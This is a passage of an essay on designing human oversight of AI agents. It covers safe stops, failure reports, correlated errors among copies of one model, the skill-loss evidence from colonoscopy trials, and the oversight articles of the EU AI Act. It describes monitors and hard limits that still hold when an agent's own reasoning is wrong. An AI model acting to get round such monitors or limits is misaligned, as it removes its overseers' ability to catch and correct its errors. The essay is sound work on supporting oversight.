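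The limits also have to work when the agent is wrong about its own state. In the drafting step, the database itself should reject the agent's changes, using the kind of independent monitor found in run-time assurance. If nobody answers a question within a set time, the agent should move to the safe stop, as an automated car does when it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre.

A useful report after the safe stop would be short:

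- Done: 600 batches copied, the unfinished batch undone and the backup on again.
- Uncertain: addresses in batches 581 to 600, because the register had begun to return the same reply for different addresses.
- No longer working: the address check. The agent cannot tell whether a new address exists.

The uncertain part is the hardest to write. A failing source may send wrong values before it goes silent. The agent therefore has to find the last point at which the source's data was trustworthy, so that the person doesn't have to work out which information to distrust, as the Air France crew had to. If the agent marks that point, the person has 20,000 doubtful records to deal with instead of 600,000. If 1% of those 20,000 were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one error.

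When the register responds again, the agent should recheck those 20 batches before it returns to normal work, because a successful reset doesn't prove that the fault is fixed. In the A320 accidents at Tallinn and on AirAsia 8501, faults returned after the crews had reset the computers.

### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

Writers have long used cockpit accidents to discuss other kinds of work. In a 2013 essay in *The Atlantic*, Nicholas Carr used crashes including Air France 447 to argue that software could erode the skills of doctors and other professionals. Madeleine Clare Elish used the same accident in 2019 to argue that people can take the blame for failures of systems over which they had little control. Both arguments apply fairly well to AI because they are about people, but the aircraft engineering applies less well.

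Agents that run copies of one model lack the protection that Airbus gets from making its computers different. Suppose a model gets 10% of a set of questions wrong. Three copies would all give the same wrong answer at most once in 1,000 questions if their errors were independent, but once in ten if their errors were identical. The real figure lies somewhere between, and a designer who doesn't know where should treat agreement among copies as weak evidence that an answer is right. In the migration, counting the records in both databases would be a better check than asking a second copy of the agent to review the first one's work. Using models from different companies may help, but they are trained on much of the same text.

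No AI agent has a certified envelope with measured limits like an airliner's. Anthropic had Claude score the risk of agents' actions from 1 to 10, but treats the scores only as rough comparisons. A designer can still set firm limits on what an agent may do, such as how many records it can delete or how much money it can spend. These limits hold even if the agent's reasoning has gone wrong, but they cannot stop a mistaken action that they permit.

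The fallback also differs from the 777's secondary mode, which is simple and long proven. Opus 4.8 is another large language model, less capable than Fable 5 but still complex and without a long record. Switching to it may limit misuse, as Anthropic intends, but would be a poor remedy for faulty reasoning.

A more basic difference is that the person may be unable to do the work. Certification rules assume an average pilot who can fly the aircraft after a failure. Someone who asks an agent to write a program may never have written one, and giving them a draft is then no safer than letting the agent act, because they will run it unread. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release, while in other fields checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. Before a company gives a job to an agent, it should name the person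 who could finish it by hand. If nobody could, the agent needs a safe way to stop and somebody to call.

People who take over office work from an AI system usually have more time than pilots do. The migration can wait until morning, so the person can read the report, look at the data and ask a colleague, which a pilot near the ground has no time to do. There are exceptions, such as an agent defending a network against an attack, and even work that isn't urgent can pile up. If one person supervises 20 agents and each needs five minutes of help every two hours, helping them takes 50 minutes of every hour. If a shared service fails and all 20 need help at once, the last one waits 95 minutes.

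On 12 February 2026, a routine update caused the part of ChatGPT's system that was carrying most of its traffic to reject requests. According to OpenAI, successful requests fell by about 35% at the worst point, and service recovered within 20 minutes. A person whose agents all depend on one service needs a plan for when they all fail at once.

### Do people lose the skill they would need?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then turned it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI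 in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

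In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once those with AI are included, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Allan Tucker of Brunel University pointed to major changes in the endoscopy department during the study. These are strong objections to the word "deskilling", but they matter less to a patient examined on a day without AI, because a bad habit and a lost skill have the same result for that patient.

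A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such effect. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI, and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
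| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's result differed significantly before and after AI. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a drop close to the one in Poland. Those doctors also gained nothing from AI while they had it, and people who get little from a tool may rely on it less. In Poland, AI was available on some days and not others, which may affect attention differently from removing it permanently.

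An editorial on a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one. One study is too little evidence to conclude that AI use generally erodes skill, and findings about polyp detection are a poor guide to what happens to people who stop writing code or contracts. The pilots in the 747 simulator flew well by hand but lost track of the flight, which suggests that researchers should test reasoning as well as detection.

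Employers could measure this themselves by switching AI off for a random sample of work, as the Polish centres did. In medicine, this can put patients at risk. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that holds in ordinary clinics, which later studies have questioned, switching AI off for 50 of every 1,000 patients would leave about four people with an undetected adenoma. In office work, switching it off usually just takes some extra time, so employers have little excuse for not knowing whether their staff can still do the job.

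### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so most programming agents and chat services fall outside it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
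- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state

For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

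The agent that stops immediately and leaves the backup off would not meet the requirement for a safe state. Article 14 does not require intermediate steps, such as limiting the agent to drafting, and it lets designers decide when a person should approve an action. Anthropic argues against laws that would require people to approve every action, on the grounds that this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its figures on automatic approval support that view, but it also sells the agents that such laws would slow down.

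Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This addresses the user who could never have done the work. It is less clear about an employee who was competent when the system arrived but has hardly done the job by hand since, because neither article calls for regular tests of unaided skill like those airline pilots take in a simulator.
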